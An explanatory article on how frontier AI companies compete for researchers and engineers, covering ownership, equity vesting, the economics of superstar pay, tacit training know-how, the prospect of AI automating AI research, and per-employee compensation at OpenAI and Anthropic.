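# How frontier AI companies compete for researchers and engineers: pay, mission and governance

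## The companies, the people they compete for and the terms of employment

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five large employers lead the field outside China: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers and hire from one another. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, an Axios overview from August 2026, describes the labs as a single connected system in which rivals invest in each other, rent the same cloud computers and recruit from "the same small pool of researchers". Salaries and company shares are the most visible part of the competition for staff. Candidates also weigh a company's stated mission, its legal structure, the computing power they could use and how much say they would have over what it builds.

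### The employers in December 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. At that point the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the rest. New investors have since diluted those stakes. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new money in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By November investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). OpenAI has several thousand employees but, as a private company, does not have to publish the number.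 As of 6 December it was still preparing to list on the stock market, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its final prospectus, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Amazon then held 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, but the Long-Term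 Benefit Trust, a separate body of financially disinterested trustees, can elect a majority of the board. Lichtenberg's statement that the seven co-founders "keep control" is therefore only partly right.

The other three belong to larger companies. Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of Google DeepMind and publishes a headcount only for the whole group. Meta founded its Meta Superintelligence Labs division on 30 June 2025, and the division had about 3,000 staff that year. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. SpaceX listed on a stock exchange that June, so by December OpenAI was the only one of the five not publicly traded, either directly or through a parent.

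Several newer research start-ups compete for the same people, though most have not yet trained a frontier model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors valued it at around $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything, according to Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab, which by August 2026 had lost four of its co-founders within a year. Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Founders, staff and venture investors own these companies, and none has to publish a headcount.

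The leading Chinese labs have a similar mix of owners. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. Alibaba and ByteDance run their labs, Qwen and Seed, in-house. Moonshot AI is private, with Alibaba among its investors. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each had fewer than 1,000 staff when it applied to list.

Headcounts like these are hard to compare. Meta's 3,000 covers one AI division, which can use the parent company's lawyers, recruiters and advertising sales staff, while Anthropic's 5,300 covers the whole company. Neither figure separates out the people whose work the labs compete for, so it helps to divide the staff by what they do.

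### Four kinds of staff

The scarcest people are those who have led a large training run. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit its data. Its leader has to decide beforehand how large the model should be and what mixture of data to use, and then judge, while thousands of expensive chips are running, whether a strange result is a passing fluctuation or a reason to stop and go back. A mistake can waste the whole run. Small experiments give only partial practice for this, and few organisations have ever paid for a full-sized run.

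A much larger group of research scientists and engineers designs the experiments, writes the training code, builds the tests and works on problems such as reasoning or safety. Some of them are famous, such as John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures and moved from Google to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Predicting protein structures is a different achievement from running the training of a large language model, but news reports tend to call people who have done either "top AI talent".

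Infrastructure specialists keep chips, networks and low-level software working together in systems so large that some part is always broken. Their skills are also used in cloud computing and chip design, so they have more possible employers than training leads do, and the labs have more places to recruit them from. Meta has a separate group for them, MSL Infra, alongside groups for research, products and building large language models.

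Labs also hire ordinary software engineers, product managers, salespeople and marketers. A lab needs more of them as it sells more, and it recruits them in the same market as any other technology company. Reports often group them with researchers. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, listed a marketing chief and the head of a cloud company's partner programme alongside a prominent researcher from Meta. Axios counted more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI but didn't break them down by job, so the number is weak evidence about researchers.

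A company can badly need one kind of employee and have too many of another. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in a division it had founded less than four months earlier, while it was still paying heavily for a few recruits. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of employee apart by job title, since OpenAI and Anthropic both give a large part of their technical staff the title "member of technical staff".

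Mealha, writing for Euronews in the spring of 2026, estimated that the scarcest group, those able to build frontier systems at scale, numbers "perhaps only a few hundred people". This is a journalist's impression, given without a source, a method or a definition of what counts as being able to build such a system. The article profiles five "AI engineers and researchers", including Alexandr Wang, who built a data-labelling company and whose value Mealha attributes to operational knowledge, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. If the few hundred include executives like these, fewer people than that could personally direct a training run. A count of every engineer whose absence would delay a run would probably be higher than a few hundred. Axios also described the pool as small but gave no number.

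The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude. Three hundred people would make up less than 6 per cent of Anthropic's staff even if all of them worked there, and they are spread over a dozen or more employers. A story about an extraordinary offer to one of them is therefore very weak evidence of what a typical employee of a frontier lab earns.

### How shares work for an employee

An offer from one of these companies normally includes a base salary, sometimes a signing bonus, and a grant of equity, meaning company shares or rights to receive or buy them. In California, where most of the American labs have their main offices, either side can generally end the employment at any time. But the employee comes to own the equity on a schedule, known as vesting, which gives people a reason to stay that the employment contract does not.

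Suppose an engineer joins a private company that has 1 billion shares. Investors have recently bought some at $100 each, so the company's valuation is $100 billion. The engineer's grant is 4,800 shares over four years, worth $480,000 at that price. The grant has a one-year vesting cliff, a minimum period of employment before any shares vest, so an engineer who leaves after eleven months gets none. At twelve months, 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that.

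After two years, the engineer owns 2,400 shares. New investors then buy 50 million newly issued shares at $300 each, putting $15 billion into the company. The press reports a valuation of $300 billion "pre-money", which counts the existing billion shares at the new price, or $315 billion "post-money", which also counts the new shares. Both figures apply the price of the new shares to every share, although the investors' shares often carry protections that employees' shares lack. On paper, the engineer's vested shares are now worth $720,000, and the 2,400 that will vest if the engineer stays two more years are worth the same amount.

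The engineer cannot spend any of this yet, because a private company's shares have no open market and the company usually restricts their sale. Staff commonly sell through a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price to investors or to the company. If a tender offer pays $300 a share and lets each person sell a fifth of their vested shares, the engineer can sell 480 for $144,000 before tax. To sell the remaining 1,920, the engineer has to wait for another tender offer or a stock-market listing.

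In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion and launched a tender offer of $5 billion to $6 billion for current and former employees at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The lower valuation equals the post-money figure less the $30 billion raised. The $5 billion to $6 billion is the size of the offer, not the amount staff actually sold. Nine months later the company listed at $1.5 trillion. Anyone who sold in February got cash but missed a roughly fourfold rise, or somewhat less after allowing for the new shares issued in between. This helps explain why, as Axios reported, researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing.

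Real grants also come in two forms, which affects how to read the headlines. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met the conditions. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants it, so its value is whatever the share is worth above that price. On the day of the listing, Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, relayed reports that Anthropic's employees had holdings worth a combined $232 billion. According to EconoTimes, that figure is the sum of 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, multiplied by $83. But staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, at an average of $2.91 a share. More importantly, the restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion, had not vested, so employees would receive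 more than a third of the reported total only if they stayed.

Staff could sell only 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Anthropic also has a Class E share for employees other than the co-founders. It carries a vote on a few matters but no claim to money, so it is not equity in the sense used here.

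Employees who leave keep their vested shares. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against the company in the spring of 2026, he confirmed that he still held a stake in it worth $7 billion. Departing employees give up their unvested shares, so a rival that wants to hire them has to make up for the loss.

### A short chronology

- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, competing for researchers with Google, where Sutskever had been working.
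- **2023:** In the year after ChatGPT's release OpenAI grew from 375 staff in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 to 300, by the counts of Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.
- **June 2025:** Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs and began a recruiting campaign aimed at researchers in rival companies.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic opened its tender offer to current and former staff.
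- **June 2026:** Anthropic (2026) announced on the first of the month that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents, and SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, went public and raised $75 billion.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic (2026) filed its listing documents publicly on the 26th, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, gave 2027 as the expected year for OpenAI's own listing.
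- **November 2026:** Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

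## Why a small number of researchers can command very high pay

In some markets a few people earn far more than others who are almost as good. Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) gives the standard explanation. Buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and a performer can reach a bigger audience without a proportional increase in effort. Before recording, a singer could fill one hall a night. A recording can reach millions of listeners, and if two recordings have the same price, most listeners will buy the one they like slightly better. The slightly better singer therefore takes most of the market and earns far more.

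Research decisions at a frontier lab scale in a similar way. Choosing a data mixture takes about as much thought for a run on a hundred thousand chips as for one on a hundred, but the consequences are far larger. Chief executives are a closer parallel than singers, since each works for one employer at a time. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) models the market for them. In its simplest version, an executive of talent T adds S × C × T to the value of a company of size S, where C is a constant for how much talent matters. Because size multiplies talent, the largest company gains most from the best executive and can outbid the rest. The extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra talent multiplied by C and by the size of the company that hires them.

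Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to data on large American companies and found that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent, but the top executive earned over 500 per cent more than the 250th. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.016 per cent is $240 million. Gabaix and Landier inferred the talent gap from pay and company size rather than measuring it, so the result shows only that tiny differences in skill would be enough to explain the pay.

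### A worked valuation

In an invented example, a lab spends $5 billion a year on research computing. One candidate would choose better experiments and waste fewer runs, making that computing 2 per cent more productive than the next-best available person would. Hiring that candidate would give the lab as much extra research as spending another $100 million a year on computing. The improvement is worth $100 million a year, provided the lab would have thought that extra computing worth buying. The comparison is with the next-best person because, if a dozen people could deliver the same improvement, the lab would hire whoever asked for least.

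Lab A also has to consider where the candidate would otherwise go. If the alternative is Lab B, and Lab A expects to lose $30 million a year in business as a result, Lab A should be willing to pay up to $130 million a year. Lab B spends $3 billion on research computing, so the same 2 per cent is worth $60 million to it. It would also lose $20 million if the candidate joined Lab A, which makes its limit $80 million.

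Suppose Lab A would pay up to $130 million for a researcher and Lab B would pay up to $80 million. Lab A has to offer at least roughly $80 million to outbid Lab B, so the price settles between the two limits. If Lab A has a good idea of Lab B's limit, it will offer a little over $80 million, but a candidate who knows how badly Lab A needs the hire can hold out for more. Without Lab B, the minimum would fall to whatever the candidate could earn outside the frontier labs. A second rich bidder can therefore add tens of millions of dollars to a researcher's pay without any change in their skill.

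The defensive sums of $30 million and $20 million pay for no research. Without them, the price would be between $60 million and $100 million.

Ning Mingliang (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that employers in practice think defensively, starting from what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Ning also reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making very large offers and called them cheap compared with the value created. Mann owns part of a company whose valuation depends on investors believing much the same thing, so his remark shows how one participant thinks but is poor evidence of what a researcher is worth.

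The 2 per cent is the least certain number in the example. If the true figure were 0.2 per cent, the direct gain to Lab A would be $10 million a year, and outsiders have no good way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

### Unpublished knowledge

A lab could get raw ability more cheaply by hiring from universities. Someone who has worked on large training runs also brings tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and rarely write down in full. Chinese researchers call it the "recipe". *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a long report on the financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), draws mostly on unnamed recruiters and employees, who say a recipe includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the route the training takes and many small tricks. The report compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where companies could not fully capture their manufacturing know-how in patents.

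Much of these researchers' value lies in knowing what failed. Companies publish some of their successes but have little reason to publish their expensive failures. Suppose a lab can think of ten ways to fix an unstable training run, and a full-scale test of each costs $10 million. A new hire who has seen seven of them fail elsewhere could save the lab up to $70 million. Trade-secret law restricts what the hire may pass on, but the hire still remembers which approaches failed.

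Few people have this knowledge. A headhunter told the reporters that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. A ByteDance recruiter remembered a 2024 list of a few hundred core researchers. These counts are close to the Euronews estimate, but they are also impressions, and they come from people paid to find scarce staff.

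When one of these researchers changes jobs, the old employer keeps its documents and other staff, but it is no longer the only company with the researcher's knowledge. Some of that knowledge leaks even before the move. Wallstreetcn reports that candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, and that interviews are the most common way technical information leaks.

Statistical evidence from a much broader group of companies suggests that AI knowledge travels with workers. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among some 16,000 American firms. It estimated how each firm's output varied with its own inputs and with the AI investments of the firms it had hired from. After allowing for the number of workers, the benefit from other firms' AI investments was two to three times as large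 as the equivalent for traditional information technology. This benefit appeared only when the previous employer had few layers of management or a habit of rapid experimentation. Wang and colleagues think these employers produce generalists who understand more of the work. Most of the firms studied use AI but do not train frontier models, so the study supports the general mechanism but can't show how much a training recipe is worth.

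The same knowledge loses value over time, partly because it spreads. Once Lab B has hired one person who knows a recipe, a second is worth much less to it, and its offers no longer help keep pay high. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that the top firms take a growing share of AI hires and occupy central positions in the network through which know-how moves, which suggests that know-how could spread quickly among them.

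Recipes also go out of date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year on average. On this crude measure, a lab following a year-old recipe would need about 2.5 times as much computing as a lab with the current one. Suppose the hire's contribution to Lab A starts at $100 million a year and halves annually. Over four years it would total $187.5 million, compared with $400 million if the knowledge kept its value. The ability to choose a good next experiment probably stays useful longer than any particular recipe, so a lab that wants to pay for four years of work has good reason to check whether a candidate has that ability or only knows a current recipe.

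### Other explanations for the same offers

High pay fits the superstar account, but it also fits less flattering explanations, such as labs bidding out of fear. The worked example already allows for a reasonable amount of fear, since losing a researcher to a rival can do real damage. Fear is a separate explanation only if labs bid more than they stand to lose, but few of them would have to do this. In an extension of their model, Gabaix and Landier showed that if a small fraction of firms decide to pay more than the others, pay can rise substantially across the whole market, because the other firms have to compete with them. A single lab that overbids could therefore raise the pay of researchers it never tries to hire.

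Labs can overpay even when nobody panics. Suppose a researcher is worth $80 million to each of five labs, but the labs don't know this and estimate $50 million, $65 million, $80 million, $95 million and $110 million. The estimates are right on average, but in open bidding the most optimistic lab wins at a little over $95 million and loses about $15 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. A lab can guard against it by bidding less than its own estimate, but this is hard if its managers believe that second place is worthless.

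The risk of overpaying is greater when the current employer is one of the bidders, because it has seen the person's work and the other bidders have not. If it declines to match an offer, the offer may be too high. One of Anthropic's co-founders publicly refused to match Meta's pay, according to Ning. But a company might also refuse because a huge raise for one person would anger everyone else, so a refusal doesn't prove that the offer was too high. A test would compare what recruits cost with what they later contributed. The labs may be able to do this for their own staff, but outsiders can't, so the overpayment objection is plausible but unproven.

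The labs may also be paying individuals for work that teams did. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou Chang, who worked on multimodal pretraining at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in 2024, with a rapid breakthrough that laid the basis for ByteDance's successful Seedance model. That may be right, but ByteDance also had many other researchers and a lot of chips. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that stay together for a long time, and a single recruit cannot bring those with them. ByteDance seems to recognise this. One employee said that it deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that if a competitor hired away one entire team, the other could fill the gap. An employer with such a backup has less reason to match an extreme offer.

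The superstar model allows for this sort of misplaced credit. Gabaix and Landier define talent as expected talent, given a person's track record, so someone with an inflated record would earn an inflated wage. The economist Moshe Adler disputes the link between talent and stardom that Rosen took for granted. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), a handbook chapter revisiting work he began publishing in 1985, argues that stars can emerge among equally talented artists because audiences want to know and talk about the same people as everyone else. A well-known researcher may similarly be valuable to a lab by attracting investors and other recruits. The lab could then be right to pay for the researcher's fame, even if a less famous colleague would run the experiments just as well.

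The last rival explanation is cheap capital, and good evidence supports it. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, tested the earlier model against the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, average firm value fell by 17 per cent and chief executives' pay by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent. If AI researchers' pay behaves similarly, it will fall when investors lose enthusiasm, however good the researchers are. Ning makes a related argument based on the buyers' finances. The four largest American cloud companies planned over $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than 70 per cent above 2025, and technology companies were borrowing more to fund it. Ning expects high pay to last only as long as the buyers' cash flow and credit do.

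This is compatible with Rosen's reasoning, because capital determines the size of the operation that skill multiplies. If Lab A's research budget halved, the same 2 per cent would be worth $50 million. The two explanations differ on who should benefit, since scarce experience ought to raise the pay of those who have it, while easy money could raise everyone's. In China, at least, pay has risen well beyond the scarce group. Wallstreetcn reports that doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. Few interns can have led a large training run, so some of the recent increase probably comes from a general boom, in addition to whatever premium the few hundred people at the top can command.

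### When AI does AI research

All of these explanations assume that a person must make the scarce decisions. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and according to economic theory this could either raise or lower human researchers' pay.

The very high pay of a small number of researchers depends largely on whether AI replaces their judgement or adds to it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. As AI improves, each unit of computing does more research and the human-only share shrinks. The model is not about wages, but it has an implication for them. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work and AI takes over 90. A researcher can now steer ten projects in the time that one used to take, and if the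 lab has enough computing to run all ten, each hour of the researcher's time is worth more. If AI then takes over the last ten hours as well, the researcher's time no longer commands a premium.

Suppose Lab A uses an AI system that chooses experiments well enough to make the lab's $5 billion of computing as productive as $11.5 billion. If the additional research is as valuable as the original, a researcher who could still improve on the system's choices by 2 per cent would be worth $230 million a year. That value would fall to zero if the researcher could no longer improve on them.

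*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first estimate of how far research computing and intellectual labour can replace each other in frontier AI development. In its baseline model they are strong substitutes, so a lab could largely make up for a shortage of researchers with more computing. But this result depends on whether progress requires full-scale experiments. If it does, computing remains scarce however much intellectual labour is available, and the ability to avoid wasting it remains valuable, though it is unclear whether people or machines will provide that ability.

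*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability directly. It divides "research taste" into choosing which problems to work on, designing experiments and interpreting results, and its benchmark covers the last two. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. To separate judgement from programming skill, the AI model under test proposes experiments in words, and a separate AI coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out and reports back. Each run can last up to 120 hours and use a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for up to 40 of them.

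For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If that attempt used 40 hours of chip time and a model matches its result in 20, the model's score is 2.

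Researchers tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' scores had doubled roughly every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including computing, and a human run cost $9,123.

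The quality of the final results improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The recent jump is therefore more in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good their results eventually become. The tasks are also smaller and better defined than frontier research, where a run can occupy thousands of chips and there may be no reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component, and the human experts produced none either.

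The study valued the human researchers' time at $119 an hour, or roughly $240,000 for a full working year. They were capable, but nothing in the study indicates that they included the few people who attract extraordinary offers. They also had to work without AI assistance, so the comparison can't show how much a leading researcher adds when working with a model, which is what a lab would be paying for.

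TasteVal doesn't test the part of taste that involves choosing what to work on, and models looked weaker at this in the summer of 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for agreement among humans. The measure favours humans because it rewards agreement with them, whether or not the proposal they preferred would have led to better research. Even so, the two benchmarks together suggest that pay for designing experiments within a set problem will fall before pay for choosing the problem.

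Axios reported in August 2026 that some researchers see "a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium" and worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of improving models. Axios did not name them or estimate how many there are. It quoted Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, who said that even clients with a great deal of equity often ask what would happen if their earnings changed.

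Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at the top companies are worried about automating their own job above all others. That statement is based on interviews about danger to society, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this does not show how many expected to earn less. A few remarks do bear on pay. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might come to do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Another expected humans to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

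The labs are still hiring people to automate AI research. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in the summer of 2026, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve their successors, according to Axios. If she and others succeed, the scarcity of researchers that justified a four-year share grant could end before the grant fully vests. Researchers who expect this have a reason to ask for more of the money up front, while labs that expect it have a reason to spread the money out.

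## What pay packages contain and how the companies compare

An offer from a frontier lab has up to four parts: a base salary, a signing payment, a bonus and equity. The base salary is paid monthly regardless of how the company performs. The signing payment is a one-time sum that often replaces shares the recruit gives up by leaving another employer, and companies commonly ask for it back from anyone who leaves within about a year. The bonus depends on a yearly review or a target. Google and Meta pay most staff a yearly bonus set as a percentage of salary, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on equity, which is usually the largest part of a researcher's offer. Companies also pay one-off bonuses to people they are afraid of losing. OpenAI did this in August 2025, and some of the payments were in the millions, according to TechSpot, a technology news site.

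Suppose a researcher is offered a salary of $350,000, a signing payment of $100,000, a bonus of 15 per cent of salary and $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. The researcher would receive just over $1 million in the first year and about $900,000 in each of the next three. A newspaper could accurately call this a $350,000 salary, a $1 million job or a $3.7 million package. The $3.7 million figure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the researcher stays for four years and that the share price doesn't change. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a recruit to Meta whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year, presumably before most of it had vested.

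### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend per employee

Company-wide averages are imperfect, but they avoid relying on a few famous exceptions. The best-known is from OpenAI, where stock-based compensation in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of some 4,000 employees, on top of salaries. Stock-based compensation is the accounting expense a company records for shares given to staff, usually measured at their value when granted. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised by TechSpot, of financial data that OpenAI shared with investors. OpenAI declined to comment.

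The total is about $6 billion. This matches the same account's projection that pay would be 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, since $6 billion is 46 per cent of about $13 billion.

Using data from Equilar, a pay research firm, the Journal compared OpenAI with 18 other large technology companies before they went public. After adjusting for inflation, OpenAI's average stock expense per employee was 34 times the typical figure over the past 25 years and seven times Google's in 2003. Those ratios imply about $44,000 per employee at the typical company and a little over $210,000 at Google, both in 2025 dollars.

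The multiple of 34 probably overstates the difference, though OpenAI's average would still be far higher after a correction. Until the mid-2000s, American accounting rules let companies record little or no expense for many share options, so the older companies' accounts can understate what they gave their staff. Some later companies granted restricted stock units that vested only if the company listed, and recorded no expense for them until it did. Facebook's stock expense before its listing was just 6 per cent of revenue on Equilar's figures, but in the quarter when it listed, in 2012, it recorded roughly $1 billion of delayed expense, or about $300,000 for each of the 3,200 people it had employed at the start of the year. Unless Equilar adjusted for missing or delayed expenses, the comparison includes most of OpenAI's equity but only part of Facebook's.

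OpenAI doesn't have to publish its total spending on pay, and the closest thing to a 2026 figure is a projection in the same investor data that stock-based compensation would grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030. That implies about $9 billion in 2026. Average stock-based compensation would stay at $1.5 million per employee only if OpenAI had about 6,000 employees.

Anthropic's figures are newer and come from its updated prospectus of 2 November, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir gives as $106,920 per employee per month. At that rate, a full year would come to $1.28 million per employee.

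Dividing $1.7 billion by three months and then by the monthly average of $106,920 gives 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes the same headcount for 30 September from the filing, so the average was almost certainly calculated from that headcount. Revenue figures partly confirm the headcount. Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the preceding twelve months. The revenue figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to about $35.3 billion for those months, which implies a little over 5,300 employees.

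Press reports still give Anthropic's headcount as about 2,500. At that headcount, the monthly cost per employee would be about $227,000, more than twice the real average. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so if it grew at a steady rate, it would have passed 2,500 around the end of 2025. The press figure was probably right then but is now out of date.

Growth this fast also makes the $106,920 figure too low, because the calculation divides a whole quarter's expense by the number of people employed on the quarter's last day, including some who had joined that week. If Anthropic grew at the same steady rate throughout the quarter, it had about 4,700 employees on average, and the monthly cost was about $120,000 per employee.

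OpenAI's $1.5 million covers only equity, while Anthropic's $1.28 million also includes cash, so comparing them requires an estimate of how much of Anthropic's expense was stock. Sacra reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter on revenue of just under $17 billion, and an "adjusted" operating margin of 15 per cent, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based compensation and charitable contributions, including about $2 billion for matching employees' donations. The two results differ by $3.1 billion, and subtracting the $2 billion suggests that stock-based compensation was probably about $1.1 billion. This estimate could easily be out by a couple of hundred million dollars, because both the margin and the $2 billion are rounded.

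On that estimate, Anthropic's stock expense was running at about $840,000 a year for each of its 5,300 employees, or somewhat more if divided by average headcount. OpenAI's was much higher, at $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Anthropic's other $600 million or so, for salaries, other cash payments and employment costs, comes to about $450,000 a year per employee, which is a very high average for a workforce that includes recruiters and sales staff.

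Equity has also driven most of the growth in Anthropic's pay bill. Its personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times those of a year earlier. Stock-based compensation accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million, according to EconoTimes. The third quarter's $1.7 billion was only about 8 per cent above the average of the previous two quarters, although the workforce was probably growing faster than that. If the two sets of accounts define staff costs in the same way, the cost per head probably fell, perhaps because the first half included one-off equity charges. Multiplying one quarter's costs by four therefore gives only a rough estimate of annual costs.

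A company's stock expense as a share of revenue depends as much on its sales as on how generously it pays. Anthropic's was about 6.5 per cent in the third quarter, close to the average of 6 per cent for technology companies before they listed, and lower than Google's 15 per cent, Palantir's 33 per cent or OpenAI's 46 per cent. But Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year earlier, and a company with revenue of $6.6 million per employee can spend a great deal on each of them without the ratio being unusually high.

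Pay is also small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost six times what it spent on employees. Raising everyone's pay by half would have cost about $850 million, or 9 per cent of the computing bill. That is a lot for a company that made a small operating loss, but the comparison helps explain why a lab is willing to pay for better researchers if it thinks they would save computing.

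### Salaries for particular jobs

None of these averages gives the pay for a particular job. Two kinds of public record do, but only for the base salary.

US employers hiring foreign specialists on H-1B visas must tell the Department of Labor what they will pay, and the department publishes the figures. Business Insider reviewed a batch of these applications from early 2025. OpenAI's 29 technical employees in the batch had an average salary of $292,115, with a range of $200,000 to $530,000. Anthropic's 14 averaged $387,500, with a range of $300,000 to $690,000. Thinking Machines Lab's four averaged $462,500. The samples are tiny and cover only people who needed a visa, but they suggest that OpenAI paid lower salaries than Anthropic while recording more equity per employee, so ranking the two companies by salary alone would give the wrong order for total pay.

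Job advertisements cover more roles, and California has required most employers to state a pay range in them since 2023. In 2025 Anthropic advertised $315,000 to $560,000 for researchers in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. OpenAI offered research scientists $295,000 to $440,000, and xAI advertised $180,000 to $440,000 for many technical jobs. Google DeepMind typically advertised $166,000 to $244,000, plus a bonus and shares, for research posts in the United States.

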